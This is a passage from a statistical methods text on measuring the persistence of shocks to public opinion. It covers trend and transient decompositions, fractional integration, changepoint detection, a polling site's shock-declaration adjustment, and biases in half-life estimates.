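The transient is clear within a month, when the total variance has doubled, but the trend takes years to detect. Ten years of data contain only ten separate one-year changes, and a variance estimated from ten values has a standard error of about 45%. Here that is 6 points, while the trend contributes only 0.9. Averaging all the polls within each year helps a good deal because it removes nearly all the polling error and most of the transient. The trend then accounts for about 0.6 of a total variance of 1.4, though there are still only ten yearly averages.

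How often a question is asked matters as much as how long the series runs. With φ = 0.95 a day, a transient shock has no measurable effect after a year. In a yearly series such as Gallup's October readings on gun laws, such a reaction would affect one reading and be gone by the next, just like polling error. A yearly series can therefore be used to estimate a trend, but not how quickly these reactions faded.

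### Bumps and bounces in presidential campaigns

Presidential campaigns produce many polls over a few months and end in an election that measures the outcome. Wlezien (2004), in *The Timeline of Presidential Election Campaigns*, asked how much of the variation in the polls is real movement and how much is survey error, and whether the real effects of campaign events last until election day or decay. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, call a lasting effect a bump and a fading one a bounce. In the model, a bump is a shock to the trend and a bounce is a shock to the transient. A bounce can change the result only if it comes too late to fade before election day.

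Erikson and Wlezien collected nearly 2,000 national polls from the 15 elections between 1952 and 2008. Polls from the start of the election year had almost no predictive power. By mid-April, when pollsters were matching the likely candidates against each other, the polls pointed to the eventual winner in 11 of the 15 elections. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 6% of the time, so that count is weak evidence on its own. In the last six months before an election, voters' intentions changed only gradually, and events such as debates rarely shifted them dramatically.

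These findings come from comparing elections with one another, not from fitting a trend and a transient to each campaign. Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson explain in *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics* that fitting each campaign is usually impractical, because polls are missing for days or weeks at a time and their error variance is large relative to the movement in opinion. In one data set covering 45 countries, about 90% of the last 200 days before an election had no poll. For each day before the vote, their method regresses the final result on that day's poll share across all the elections. A slope of 0.8 means that a lead of 10 points should shrink to 8 by election day.

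That slope measures how far to trust a lead, whatever created it, so it is not an estimate of the persistence of an opinion shock. Parties start from different levels in different elections, and those differences carry through to the result whether or not the shocks last. Suppose that campaigns follow the daily example and that the trend differs between elections with a standard deviation of 5 points. The slope 200 days before the vote would be 25/(25 + 4 + 2.5), or 0.79, even though less than 1% of the variance of the daily shocks in that example is permanent.

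Party conventions come closer to a test of single shocks because their dates are known in advance. Wink and co-authors examined Gallup and Harris polls from the seven campaigns between 1964 and 1988. A convention typically added 5 to 7 points to the nominee's standing, and the effects lasted well into the general election campaign. The party out of power, which held its convention first, got an additional temporary gain. A convention can therefore produce both a lasting bump and a temporary bounce, much like the 10-point shock with a 30% permanent share.

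However, change that lasts until election day need not come from a permanent shock. Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011), in *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns*, contrast the random-walk view of campaigns, in which support is always equally likely to rise or fall, with a mean-reversion view. On the second view, the economy and partisanship largely determine the result, and the campaign gives voters a chance to reach positions they were already disposed to take. Early polls deviate from their long-run level, and the movement during the campaign is that deviation fading, so the polls may shift and stay shifted without any change in the trend.

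Bafumi, Gelman and Park (2004), in *What Does "Do Campaigns Matter?" Mean?*, looked for such reversion in interviews with 29,544 people during the 2000 campaign. They used a survey from the 1996 election to estimate weights for predicting a person's vote from characteristics such as race, income, ideology and party identification, and applied those weights to successive groups of about 1,000 respondents in 2000. If campaigns return voters to the same predispositions, the 1996 weights should fit better as the election approaches, and they did. By the end, about 80% of the 1996 prediction carried over. Bafumi and colleagues could not tell whether the other 20% reflected lasting effects of the campaign or predispositions missing from their model. Their test also relies on one pair of elections and treats party identification as a predisposition, although it can itself change.

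The 2024 election pointed in the same direction. *Presidential campaign effects are small* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, lists five forecasts from models that use factors such as economic conditions and the president's popularity. It puts their average for Kamala Harris at 48.8% of the two-party vote, against a result of 49.2%. The five forecasts ranged from 47.2% to 50.1%. A forecast of an even split would also have missed by less than a point, so one close election does little to show which of the two views is right.

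Over a long enough period, the permanent part varies more than the transient part, however small its shocks. The transient has a fixed variance because old shocks fade as new ones arrive, whereas the variance of the accumulated trend steps grows in proportion to time. In the daily example, the trend moves with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points over a 200-day campaign, against 2 points for the transient. The two standard deviations are equal after 1,600 days, or about four and a half years, and the trend's is larger from then on.

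Enns, Moehlecke and Wlezien (2021), in *Detecting true relationships in time series data with different orders of integration*, call a series of this kind "combined" and suggest that many political series that look like pure random walks are combined. They also simulated how often a standard test, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, recognises one. The test assumes a permanent component unless the data tend to return to an average. With 100 observations, φ = 0.5, and equally large permanent and fading shocks, it correctly kept that assumption in 78.6% of the simulations. In the daily example the fading shocks have about 150 times the variance of the permanent ones, so the test would miss the permanent component far more often in a short series.

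Conclusions about how long changes in party identification last can depend on whether the model has a permanent component. *What Moves Macropartisanship?* (Erikson, Mackuen and Stimson, 1998) found that the balance between Democrats and Republicans, among Americans who identify with a party, reflects accumulated political and economic news and not merely the president's current popularity. *Macropartisanship Revisited* (2023) instead uses an autoregression with no permanent component. Its estimate for 1953 to 2021 implies that a quarter of a shock remains after four years, and the form of the model guarantees that this remainder will also eventually disappear.

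### The Beveridge–Nelson decomposition and correlated shocks

The trend can also be defined without specifying a transient. In 1981, the economists Stephen Beveridge and Charles Nelson proposed that the trend of a series today is the best forecast of its value in the distant future, after subtracting any steady growth. A transient worth 7 points today adds 7φ^h to the forecast h days ahead. This shrinks toward zero as h grows, so a forecast far enough ahead contains only the trend. A researcher fits an ordinary forecasting model to the series, finds the value that its long-range forecasts approach after subtracting steady growth, and calls the difference between today's value and that limit the cycle.

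The two methods long gave contradictory results for the American economy. Trend-and-cycle models produced a smooth trend with large, long cycles, while Beveridge–Nelson produced a volatile trend with small, brief cycles. Morley, Nelson and Zivot (2001), in *Why Are Beveridge-Nelson and Unobserved-Component Decompositions of GDP So Different?*, proved that the long-run forecast and the Kalman filter's estimate of the trend are identical if the forecasting model and the trend-and-cycle model imply the same autocovariances. The results had differed because researchers using the trend-and-cycle model routinely assumed that shocks to the trend and shocks to the cycle are uncorrelated.

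Morley and colleagues estimated the model with and without that assumption, using quarterly GDP from 1947 to 1998 and a cycle with two lags.

| | Uncorrelated shocks | Correlation estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of trend shocks | 0.69% | 1.24% |
| Length of the cycle | 7.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Correlation of trend and cycle shocks | 0 (assumed) | −0.91 |

Allowing the permanent and transitory shocks to be correlated nearly doubled the estimated size of the permanent shocks and reproduced the Beveridge–Nelson cycle. A test only narrowly rejected zero correlation (p = 0.048), and the 95% interval for the correlation was wide.

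A negative correlation can arise when a series adjusts slowly to a lasting change. Morley and colleagues give the example of an invention such as the internet, which raises the economy's long-run path at once while actual output takes time to catch up, so the trend jumps up and the cycle drops by nearly as much. Public opinion might behave this way when an argument spreads slowly. A reaction that overshoots, as after a convention or a mass shooting, would give a positive correlation, since the lasting and fading parts move in the same direction.

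The assumption that shocks are uncorrelated also limits how much persistence a model can estimate. Under it, a one-point surprise can never raise the long-run forecast by more than one point. Without the restriction, Morley and colleagues estimated a rise of 1.28 points for each point of surprise in GDP. A model with uncorrelated shocks could not represent opinion that keeps moving in the same direction after the first reaction.

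For GDP, the cycle's two lags supplied enough information to estimate the correlation, whereas a transient with one lag does not. In the daily example, the autocovariances determine φ, the polling error and the variance of the trend steps, but many combinations of correlation and transient variance would produce the same autocovariances. The table gives three such combinations. Its last column is the average permanent change per point of an opinion shock.

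| Assumed correlation | Standard deviation of transient shocks | Average permanent share of a shock |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.58 points | 8% |
| 0 | 0.62 points | 0.6% |
| −1 | 0.68 points | −8% |

A negative share means that opinion eventually settles on the opposite side of where it started. All three versions have the same likelihood, the same forecasts, and the same filtered estimates of today's trend and transient. The choice between them therefore doesn't matter for forecasting, but it does matter for estimating how much of a typical shock lasts. More polls of this one series would not settle which version is right. Evidence from outside the series might, such as the dates of events and how opinion moved after each of them.

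Even a well-estimated correlation between trend and cycle shocks does not show which influences the other. *Trend-Cycle Decomposition*, which also uses American GDP, finds that trend shocks entering the cycle and cycle shocks entering the trend can produce the same negative correlation. In opinion research, the corresponding question would be whether a lasting change of mind causes a temporary reaction or a temporary reaction has a lasting effect.

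Both methods also assume that the trend is a pure random walk. Iwata and Li (2011), in *Why are Trend Cycle Decompositions of Alternative Models So Different?*, treat this as one of the restrictions that define the components, alongside uncorrelated shocks. *Fractional trends and cycles in macroeconomic time series* (2020) relaxes this assumption by estimating from the data how strongly long-run shocks accumulate. For American economic data, this gives a smoother trend and a more persistent cycle than the random-walk version, so some movements that would be classed as permanent under a random walk are classed as slowly fading instead.

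## Sudden shifts and slowly fading memory

In the trend-plus-transient model, a shock either lasts forever or fades at a constant rate. But a real shock may fade more and more slowly, so that part of it remains decades later, or real opinion may stay stable for years and then shift all at once. Statisticians describe slow fading with fractional integration and sudden shifts with changepoints. Both can fit a poll series that also looks like a trend plus a transient, but they imply different predictions of how long the next shock will last.

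### Shocks that fade more and more slowly

Fractional integration fills the gap between white noise and a random walk. Let L stand for "the value one period earlier", so that Lx(t) = x(t − 1). The model is

(1 − L)^d x(t) = u(t)

where d is the order of integration. When d is 0, the left side is x(t) and opinion is white noise. When d is 1, the left side is x(t) − x(t − 1) and opinion is a random walk. Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson (2000), in *Fractional integration methods in political science*, explain that older models force a researcher to choose between these two values, whereas the fractional model lets d take any value and can add ordinary short-run terms.

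With d = 0.7, expanding the bracket as a power series gives

x(t) = 0.7x(t − 1) + 0.105x(t − 2) + 0.0455x(t − 3) + … + u(t)

Today's opinion depends on the whole of its past, with weights that shrink slowly and add up to 1. The persistence of a shock follows from a simple rule. It starts at ψ(0) = 1, and then

ψ(h) = ψ(h − 1) × (h − 1 + d)/h

With d = 0.7, the shock keeps 70% of its size in the first period. In the tenth period it keeps 97% of what was left, and in the hundredth 99.7%. At long horizons the rule is close to

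ψ(h) ≈ h^(d − 1)/Γ(d)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions and equals 1.30 at 0.7. The approximation gives 39% after 10 periods, against an exact 38%, and 19% after 100. Decay that follows a power of time in this way is called long memory. The table compares it with a first-order autoregression that has the same persistence at 10 periods.

| Periods after the shock | Left with d = 0.7 | Left with φ = 0.908 |
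|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 91% |
| 10 | 38% | 38% |
| 100 | 19% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0% |

A half-life is a poor measure of how long such a shock lasts. Half of the shock is gone after four periods, but a quarter remains after 42 periods and an eighth after about 430. Each further halving takes about ten times as long as the one before, whereas in an autoregression every halving takes the same time.

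If d is below 1, each shock eventually disappears. But if d is 0.5 or more, shocks fade so slowly that the variance of opinion grows without limit, as in a random walk. With only a few decades of polls, it can be very hard to tell a series with d = 0.8 from one with a small permanent component.

### Voters who forget at different rates

The main argument for long memory in public opinion concerns the public as a whole, since few individuals would still be reacting to an event from 100 months ago. In 1980 the economist Clive Granger showed that adding together many autoregressions with different values of φ can produce a fractionally integrated total. Box-Steffensmeier and Smith (1996) applied this to party identification in *The Dynamics of Aggregate Partisanship*. They turned each of the main theories of how individuals acquire and change a party loyalty into an ideal type of voter, then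 worked out what pattern over time each type implied for the whole electorate.

Suppose a single piece of news moves every voter by the same amount. Voters with a low φ soon return to their old positions, so those still affected are increasingly voters with a high φ, and the average rate of return falls. In one case, where φ varies between voters according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.7 and 0.3, the average response exactly equals the fractional response with d = 0.7 at every horizon.

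Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson apply the same argument to approval of Congress. People who follow politics closely may judge Congress on events from long ago, while others go by impressions from the last month. They also cite work by Byers and Peel on party popularity in the United Kingdom from 1960 to 1995, which distinguishes committed voters, who rely on partisanship, from uncommitted ones, who rely on the government's performance.

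Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson overstate the argument when they write that such mixtures will be fractionally integrated. Granger's result requires values of φ that spread up to 1. If there were only two kinds of voter, each with its own φ below 1, the effect of a shock on the total would be the sum of two transients and would eventually fade at the constant rate of the slower one. Differences between voters make long memory possible, but whether a series has it depends on how many voters have a φ very close to 1.

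Box-Steffensmeier and Smith concluded that American partisanship from 1953 to 1992 was fractionally integrated and that the effects of a shock last for years, rather than months or decades. This challenged both theories of long-lived party systems and earlier work on macropartisanship. With power-law decay, however, how long a shock lasts depends on how much of it must disappear before it counts as over. If d were 0.7 in quarterly data, half of a shock would disappear in one year, but a quarter would remain after ten.

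### Whether a short series can reveal d

Estimating d requires many observations, because long memory is distinguished by its behaviour at long horizons. Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson estimated d at 0.72, with a standard error of 0.23, for quarterly approval of Congress from 1974 to 1993. The 95% interval excludes 0 but includes 1, so the shocks might be permanent. Without short-run terms, the share of a shock remaining after ten years would be 28% at d = 0.72, 2% at the bottom of the interval, and 100% at d = 1.

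Their model also had three autoregressive and three moving-average terms, so it used seven parameters to describe the dynamics of about 80 quarters of data. The manual for the statistics program Stata warns against fitting just three such parameters to 372 observations, according to *Erratum for Keele, Linn, and Webb (2016)*, the corrected text of an article in the journal Political Analysis.

Keele and colleagues were answering Taylor Grant and Matthew Lebo, who had argued in the same journal that many political series are fractionally integrated and that 64 observations are enough to estimate d. Keele's team simulated series with known values of d and applied the usual maximum likelihood estimator. With a true d of 0.2 and 100 observations, the estimates ran from −0.18 to 0.36. When the series also contained a moving-average term, they ran from −0.80 to 0.30. The team gave the estimator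 the correct short-run terms, which analysts working with real data don't know.

Keele and colleagues also simulated series with no fractional integration. The table shows how often the estimate of d still differed significantly from zero, which should happen 5% of the time.

| Short-run terms in the series | 100 observations | 250 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 9% | 13% |
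| Autoregressive | 32% | 34% | 21% |
| Moving average | 16% | 34% | 12% |
| Both | 69% | 53% | 27% |

Keele and colleagues read these figures as a risk of finding fractional integration where there is none. The average estimate of d was below zero in every row, and as low as −0.53 for the shortest series with both terms. A negative d means that shocks die out faster than the short-run terms alone would imply. Most of these false findings would therefore probably make shocks to opinion seem to fade too quickly, rather than falsely suggest long memory.

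In their reply, Lebo and Grant defended fractional methods as a way to compare unlike series. An analyst filters each series with its own model, including its own d, then tests whether the unexpected movements in the two series are related. Enns and Wlezien (2017), in *Understanding Equation Balance in Time Series Regression*, quote this reply and dispute the need for such filtering. They simulated pairs of unrelated series, one stationary and one a random walk, with 50 and with 1,000 observations. An ordinary regression with lagged terms found a false relationship only about 5% of the time. They also argue that filtering can hide real relationships. Their example is a study that found effects of politics and policy on the income share of the richest 1% of Americans. Grant and Lebo found no such effects in their fractional reanalysis.

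This part of the dispute is about relationships between series, where an imprecise estimate of d may do limited harm. It does more harm when estimating persistence, because d alone determines how fast a shock fades in the long run. None of the five studies that Grant and Lebo re-examined had more than 60 time points, and Keele and colleagues advise simpler models and limited conclusions for series with fewer than 250. A monthly poll takes more than 20 years to produce that many. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) noted substantial disagreement over how useful fractional methods are for political data, especially in short series.

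### Steps, pulses and ramps

A changepoint model starts from a different idea of how opinion moves. It assumes that the level, slope or variance of a series stays constant for long stretches and changes at a few dates. Three shapes of change matter for persistence:

- In a step, opinion moves to a new level and stays there.
- In a pulse, opinion moves to a new level and later returns.
- In a ramp, opinion moves to a new level gradually, over many polls.

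A step is a permanent shock. A pulse has a persistence of 100% until it ends and zero afterwards, whereas a transient fades gradually. A ramp looks like a series of small permanent shocks in the same direction.

The usual method for finding breaks in a complete series is least-squares segmentation, which the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed in 1998. For changes in level, it works as follows.

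1. Choose the smallest number of polls that may form a segment and the largest number of breaks to consider.
2. For every possible segment, calculate the average reading and the sum of squared deviations from it.
3. To place one break, try every permitted date and keep the one with the smallest total. To place two, try every date for the later break and combine it with the best single break before that date. Continue in the same way for more.
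4. Keep an extra break only if it reduces the total by more than a search through so many dates would achieve by chance.

If eight polls read 50, 51, 49, 50, 53, 54, 52 and 53, their squared deviations from the overall average of 51.5 add up to 22. A break in the middle gives averages of 50 and 53 and cuts the total to 4. Moving the break by one poll in either direction raises it to 11.2, so the middle is clearly the best date.

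It is less clear whether there was a break at all. Each poll of 1,000 people has a sampling variance of 2.5, and the reduction of 18 divided by 2.5 is 7.2. If the analyst had known the date beforehand, any value above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level. Because the method picks the best of several dates, the threshold is about 8.6, so the result from these eight polls is not significant. Equivalently, the jump is 2.7 standard errors and would need to be about 2.9.

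Segmentation can go wrong when opinion moves gradually. A model with only level shifts would represent the long decline in support for stricter gun laws before 2011 as a series of separate breaks. Letting each segment have its own slope avoids this but adds a parameter per segment.

### How many polls it takes

Three standard errors is therefore a reasonable standard for a jump whose date nobody knew in advance. The difference between two averages of n polls has a variance of 5/n when each poll has 1,000 respondents. Setting the size of the change equal to three standard errors gives

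n = 45/size²

for the number of polls needed on each side. A three-point step needs five polls before it and five after. Seeing that half of it has faded means detecting a change of 1.5 points, which takes 20 polls at the peak and 20 at the lower level. Halving the size of a change always quadruples the number of polls.

These figures understate how many polls are needed. With exactly this many, the observed difference falls short of three standard errors half the time, and a 90% chance of passing the test requires about twice as many. If the polls have a true error variance of 5, like the one in the earlier Kalman filter example, the numbers double again. The calculation also assumes that opinion stays at its peak while pollsters collect 20 readings. If the reaction is already fading, the peak average is too low and the fade looks smaller than it was. Fitting a decay curve also uses the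 polls in between, but this helps only if the analyst has the right shape of curve.

When the date of a shift is known from the news, the threshold for detecting it drops to about two standard errors, and a three-point step needs only two or three polls on each side. Knowing the date doesn't help estimate how long the shift will last. A step and a pulse predict identical readings until the pulse ends, so no number of polls from the first days after a jump can distinguish them. At the onset of a shock, any estimate of its persistence has to come from earlier shocks or from knowledge of the event.

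### Watching for a change as polls arrive

Segmentation is applied to a finished series, whereas Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, updates its estimates with every new poll. It keeps a probability for each possible run length, the number of polls since the last change. The user supplies a range of levels that opinion might move to and a hazard, H, which is the probability of a change before any given poll.

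1. For each possible run length, forecast the new reading from the polls in that run alone.
2. Multiply the probability of each run length by how likely the actual reading was under its forecast.
3. Split each result in two. A share 1 − H goes to the same run, now one poll longer, and a share H goes to a new run that starts after this poll.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a long run of polls has fixed the level at 50%. The hazard is 1%, and a new level would be distributed around the old one with a standard deviation of five points. Then every poll starts to show 53%. The probability that the level has changed is 2% after the first such poll, 8% after the second, 30% after the third, 69% after the fourth and 92% after the fifth. The method detects the change at about the same point as the three-standard-error rule.

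If the readings later return to 50%, the method reports another changepoint. Like the local level model, it treats a reaction that faded as two unrelated permanent moves. Its forecast of how long the new level will last depends only on the hazard. A hazard of 1% implies that a level lasts 100 polls on average, whatever caused the latest change. An analyst can estimate the hazard from past breaks, but two or three breaks give a very rough figure. Engineers can use the same detector to make a learner discard old data after a change, and the hazard then affects how often it does so.

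### One break or long memory

A single sudden shift in opinion can make a series look as if it has long memory. Researchers recognise long memory by autocorrelations that decline slowly as the gap between observations grows. Suppose there are 200 polls of 1,000 people, with opinion fixed at 50% for the first 100 polls and at 53% for the rest. Two polls from the same side of the shift tend to fall on the same side of the overall average, even if they are far apart. The expected autocorrelation is about 0.47 between neighbouring polls, 0.40 between polls ten apart and 0.26 between polls thirty apart. In a first-order autoregression with the same autocorrelation between neighbouring polls, the autocorrelation between polls ten apart would be almost zero.

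Keele and colleagues cite several econometric studies of this problem and add that outliers can have the same effect. Real long memory can also be mistaken for sudden shifts. A series that has it stays above its average for long periods and then below it, and segmentation will often place breaks between those periods.

The two explanations compete in the case of American party identification. Meffert, Norpoth and Ruhil (2001), in *Realignment and Macropartisanship*, attributed much of its movement over half a century to one large, lasting shift towards the Republicans, set off by the 1980 election. Neither presidential approval nor consumer sentiment explained the shift, although everyday politics produced smaller fluctuations. Box-Steffensmeier and Smith had found fractional integration in data that include the same election.

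The two readings imply different persistence. If partisanship is fractionally integrated, every shock fades in the same way, and the 1980 shift has been shrinking ever since. If there was a single break, ordinary shocks may fade within months while one exceptional shock has not faded at all. In Erikson, Mackuen and Stimson's account, by contrast, many ordinary shocks are partly permanent.

One check is to subtract separate averages for the periods before and after 1980 and estimate d again. If a break caused the appearance of long memory, d should fall to near zero. But d would also fall somewhat if the long memory were real, because subtracting the two averages removes some of the slow wandering that long memory produces. A drop in d is therefore only weak evidence for a break, while a d that stays high is good evidence that one break isn't the whole explanation. More data would help most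 if they contained other large shifts, because a series with one shift that hasn't ended provides only a single, incomplete example of how long such shifts last.

### A polling average with declared shocks

Pollsters who publish daily averages cannot wait for 20 polls. *Making polling averages react to campaign events* (2026), from the polling site 50+1, describes how the site changed its model after its average missed a sudden fall in support. Eric Swalwell, a former member of the House of Representatives, suspended his campaign for governor of California on 13 April 2026 after several women accused him of sexual misconduct. New polls put him in the low single digits, but on 28 April the average still had him at 11.8%, within a point of where it had been all spring.

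The site's model is a random walk whose daily steps follow a Laplace distribution. Compared with a normal distribution of the same variance, this makes very small and very large steps more common. The chance that a step exceeds s points in either direction is e^(−s/b), where b is the average size of a step, usually about 0.3 points. With b at 0.3, the probability of a move of more than 3 points in a day is about 1 in 22,000. That is far higher than under the normal distribution, but still low enough for the model to treat most of a sudden collapse as polling error.

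The model also pulls each day's estimate towards an anchor, a moving average that gives recent polls more weight. This speeds up the computation and does no harm in quiet periods. After the withdrawal, however, the anchor still included earlier polls, which kept the estimate high.

50+1 made two changes, both of which depend on a person declaring a shock. On the day of the shock, the average permitted step becomes ten times as large. It then shrinks by a constant fraction each day and returns to normal after about 14 days. With b at 3 points instead of 0.3, the chance of a daily move of more than 3 points rises to 37%. The person declares only the date, and the polls determine the direction and size of the move. In the earlier Kalman filter example, a tenfold rise in the standard deviation of the daily shock would raise the gain for a poll of 1,000 people from 0.17 to 0.79.

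The site also changes the anchor, giving 80% of the weight to a second moving average of polls taken after the shock and 20% to the average of all polls. If the new polls averaged 3% and all polls averaged 11.8%, the anchor would be 4.8%. Including older polls prevents one or two early readings from setting the new level on their own, and the older polls' influence fades as new ones accumulate.

With these changes, Swalwell's average dropped sharply in mid-April and reached 3.2% by 29 April. This shows that the adjustment works as intended, but it is not an independent test because Swalwell's case prompted the adjustment. The tenfold rise and the 14 days are starting values that the model can revise using the polls. The site describes the 80/20 split as ad hoc, and it would benefit from testing on past primaries.

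Declaring shocks by hand also requires judgement about what counts as one. A false declaration does limited damage if polls remain steady, but it makes the average more sensitive to noise for two weeks. One reader asked the site to mark every declared shock. 50+1 now uses the method for all primaries and is testing it on general elections, but has no immediate plans to use it for presidential approval, which in its research responds to events more predictably.

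The 14 days describe how long opinion may move unusually fast, not how long a shift persists. In the underlying random walk, every move is still permanent. That assumption is sensible for a candidate who has left the race, because we know what happened. It is harder to justify when a candidate's support jumps after a debate, since the gain may fade.

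## Why half-life estimates are often wrong

Even with a sensible model, an analyst can estimate the half-life badly. Polling error and short series usually make shocks seem to fade faster than they do, while smoothing and averaging the data make them seem to last longer than they do. These errors can be large and may not cancel out.

### Measurement error

The simplest estimate of φ is the lag-one autocorrelation of the poll readings, which is the correlation between each reading and the one before it. Independent polling errors add to the variance of the readings but not to the covariance between neighbouring ones. The observed autocorrelation is therefore

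φ × reliability

where reliability is the variance of true opinion divided by the variance of the readings. With φ = 0.95 and a reliability of 0.7, the autocorrelation is 0.665. An analyst who took this for φ would report a half-life of 1.7 periods, when the true one is 13.5.

One way to correct this is to divide the autocorrelation at lag 2 by the autocorrelation at lag 1. The autocorrelation at lag k is the reliability times φ^k, so the reliability cancels and leaves φ. Here the ratio is 0.632/0.665 = 0.95, which is correct. However, the ratio is sensitive to sampling error. If chance lowered the lag-2 autocorrelation to 0.60, the estimated half-life would be 6.7 periods, and if chance raised it to 0.665, the estimate would be infinite.

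State-space estimation is usually more precise because it uses every lag and can calculate the sampling variance from the sample sizes. *Measurement Models for Time Series Analysis* compared state-space estimation with regression on simulated series in which φ was 0.88 and the shocks had a variance of 5. The table gives the average estimates from 100 simulations at each level of error and the half-lives they imply.

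| Variance of measurement error | Regression | Half-life | Kalman filter | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.845 | 4.1 | 0.885 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 0.721 | 2.1 | 0.870 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 0.545 | 1.1 | 0.876 | 5.2 |

The true half-life is 5.4 periods. The regression estimates are close to what the reliability formula predicts: 0.84, 0.72 and 0.52.

The correction was smaller in real opinion data. It raised φ from 0.70 to 0.72 for quarterly opposition to nuclear power in the 1980s, and from 0.90 to 0.94 for Americans' expectations about business conditions from 1960 to 1993. The second increase was not statistically significant, but it lengthens the half-life from 6.4 quarters to 10.5.

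The correction is only as accurate as the assumed error variance, and polls have more error than their sample sizes imply. Suppose the reliability is 0.7 but the analyst subtracts only half of the true error variance. The corrected φ is then 0.665/0.85 = 0.78, and the half-life is 2.8 periods, still far too short.

Correcting for polling error can also go too far. Long (2025) examines a standard model for repeated interviews with the same people, in which a person's true position depends only on their position at the previous interview. If earlier positions also matter, the model can underestimate reliability and overestimate stability. Poll series can have the same problem. Suppose polls measure opinion perfectly, and opinion is the sum of two independent transients of equal variance, one with φ = 0.5 and the other with φ = 0.95. The first two autocorrelations are 0.725 and 0.576. Their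 ratio implies a single φ of 0.79 and a reliability of 0.91, so 9% of the variance looks like polling error when it is real, short-lived movement.

### Short series

Even with perfect measurement, least squares tends to underestimate φ in a short series, because the analyst has to estimate the average that opinion returns to from the same readings. If opinion spends most of the period above its true average, the estimated average is too high. The readings then seem to stay closer to the average, and to return to it sooner, than they really do.

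*Exactly Unbiased Estimation of First Order Autoregressive-Unit Root Models* (Andrews) develops a correction for the bias in series with normally distributed shocks. *Median-Unbiased Estimation in DF-GLS Regressions and the PPP Puzzle* (Lopez, Murray and Papell, 2009) reprints figures for the size of the bias, which the table converts into half-lives, in periods. Half of all least-squares estimates would fall below the value shown.

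| True φ | True half-life | 50 readings | 100 readings | 200 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.93 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.97 | 22.8 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 1 | infinite | 7.7 | 15.8 | 31.2 |

The bias is worst for the most persistent series. Every shock to a random walk is permanent, but 100 readings typically give an estimated half-life of 16 periods.

Median-unbiased estimation works backwards from such figures.

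1. For each possible φ, simulate many series as long as the real one.
2. Estimate φ in each by least squares, and record the median estimate.
3. Find the φ whose median equals the estimate from the real series.

For example, a least-squares estimate of 0.897 for φ from 100 readings becomes 0.93 after correction, because 0.897 is the median estimate when the true φ is 0.93. This raises the estimated half-life from 6.4 periods to 9.6. The corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

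The same simulations give a 90% confidence interval for φ of 0.85 to 1, because an estimate of 0.897 would be unusually high if φ were below about 0.85 but would not be unusually low even if φ were 1. The interval for the half-life therefore runs from about four periods to infinity. If the readings are monthly, the interval is this wide even with more than eight years of polls.

Intervals for the half-life are often lopsided because the half-life rises steeply as φ approaches 1. A seemingly narrow interval for φ, from 0.90 to 0.99, corresponds to half-lives from 6.6 to 69 periods. Reporting the half-life at the midpoint of the φ interval, 12 periods, with a symmetrical margin of error would misrepresent the data.

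Economists have had the same trouble with real exchange rates, which are exchange rates adjusted for price levels. By the mid-1990s, studies had converged on half-lives of three to five years for deviations from their long-run level. Cashin and McDermott (2003), in *An Unbiased Appraisal of Purchasing Power Parity*, argued that such conventional estimates are biased downward and used median-unbiased ones instead. Lopez and colleagues used over a century of yearly data for nine countries and obtained a median half-life of 7.5 years, with median interval limits of 2.9 and 21 years. A different regression and lag-selection rule, also with a median-unbiased correction, reduced the median half-life to 5.0 years. Earlier studies that used only data since 1973 had mostly found intervals from just over one year to infinity.

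In *Approximately Median-Unbiased Estimation of Autoregressive Models*, Andrews and Chen (1994) extended the correction to models with more than one lag, where it is only approximate. In one set of 14 economic series, they estimated that shocks to eight were permanent.

The standard tables assume that the readings contain no measurement error, so they correct only one of the two faults. For the earlier series with a reliability of 0.7, they would raise an autocorrelation of 0.665 from 100 polls only to about 0.69. An analyst can address both faults by simulating the whole state-space model with the same poll dates and sample sizes as the real series, then checking how far the estimates are from the φ used in the simulation.

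### Trend variances estimated as zero

Maximum likelihood often estimates the variance of a slow-moving trend as exactly zero. When the trend is small, chance can make the long-run movement in a sample no larger than the other components would produce alone. The best-fitting value would then be zero or less, and since a variance cannot be negative, the estimate is zero. Statisticians call this the pile-up problem.

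Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, calculated how often the standard deviation of the trend steps is estimated as zero. The frequency depends on the number of readings multiplied by the standard deviation of the trend steps, divided by the long-run standard deviation of the rest of the series. The long-run standard deviation accounts for slow transients, which add more noise to long averages than independent errors do. It is 12.6 points in the earlier daily example, where the transient had a standard deviation of 2 points and φ = 0.95, while the trend steps had a standard deviation of 0.05 points.

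In that example, Stock and Watson's figures give roughly these chances of a zero estimate when the trend does exist. The two versions of maximum likelihood differ in how they treat the trend's unknown starting level.

| Length of daily series | Starting level estimated | Starting level treated as random | Median-unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 59% | 45% |
| 4 years | 58% | 29% | 20% |
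| 10 years | 15% | 6% | 3% |

A zero estimate makes every shock in the model fade. This would do little harm over a single campaign, but over a decade the model would wrongly predict that opinion returns to a fixed average.

Stock and Watson's remedy resembles Andrews's. They test whether the trend is constant, then find the variance of changes in the trend for which the observed test result would be the median. For growth in American GDP per person from 1947 to 1995, one version of maximum likelihood gave a constant trend of 1.8% a year. The largest median-unbiased estimate implied that the trend fell from about 2.3% in the 1950s to 1.4% in the early 1990s. The 90% interval for that estimate still included a constant trend, so a slowdown was compatible with the data but not established.

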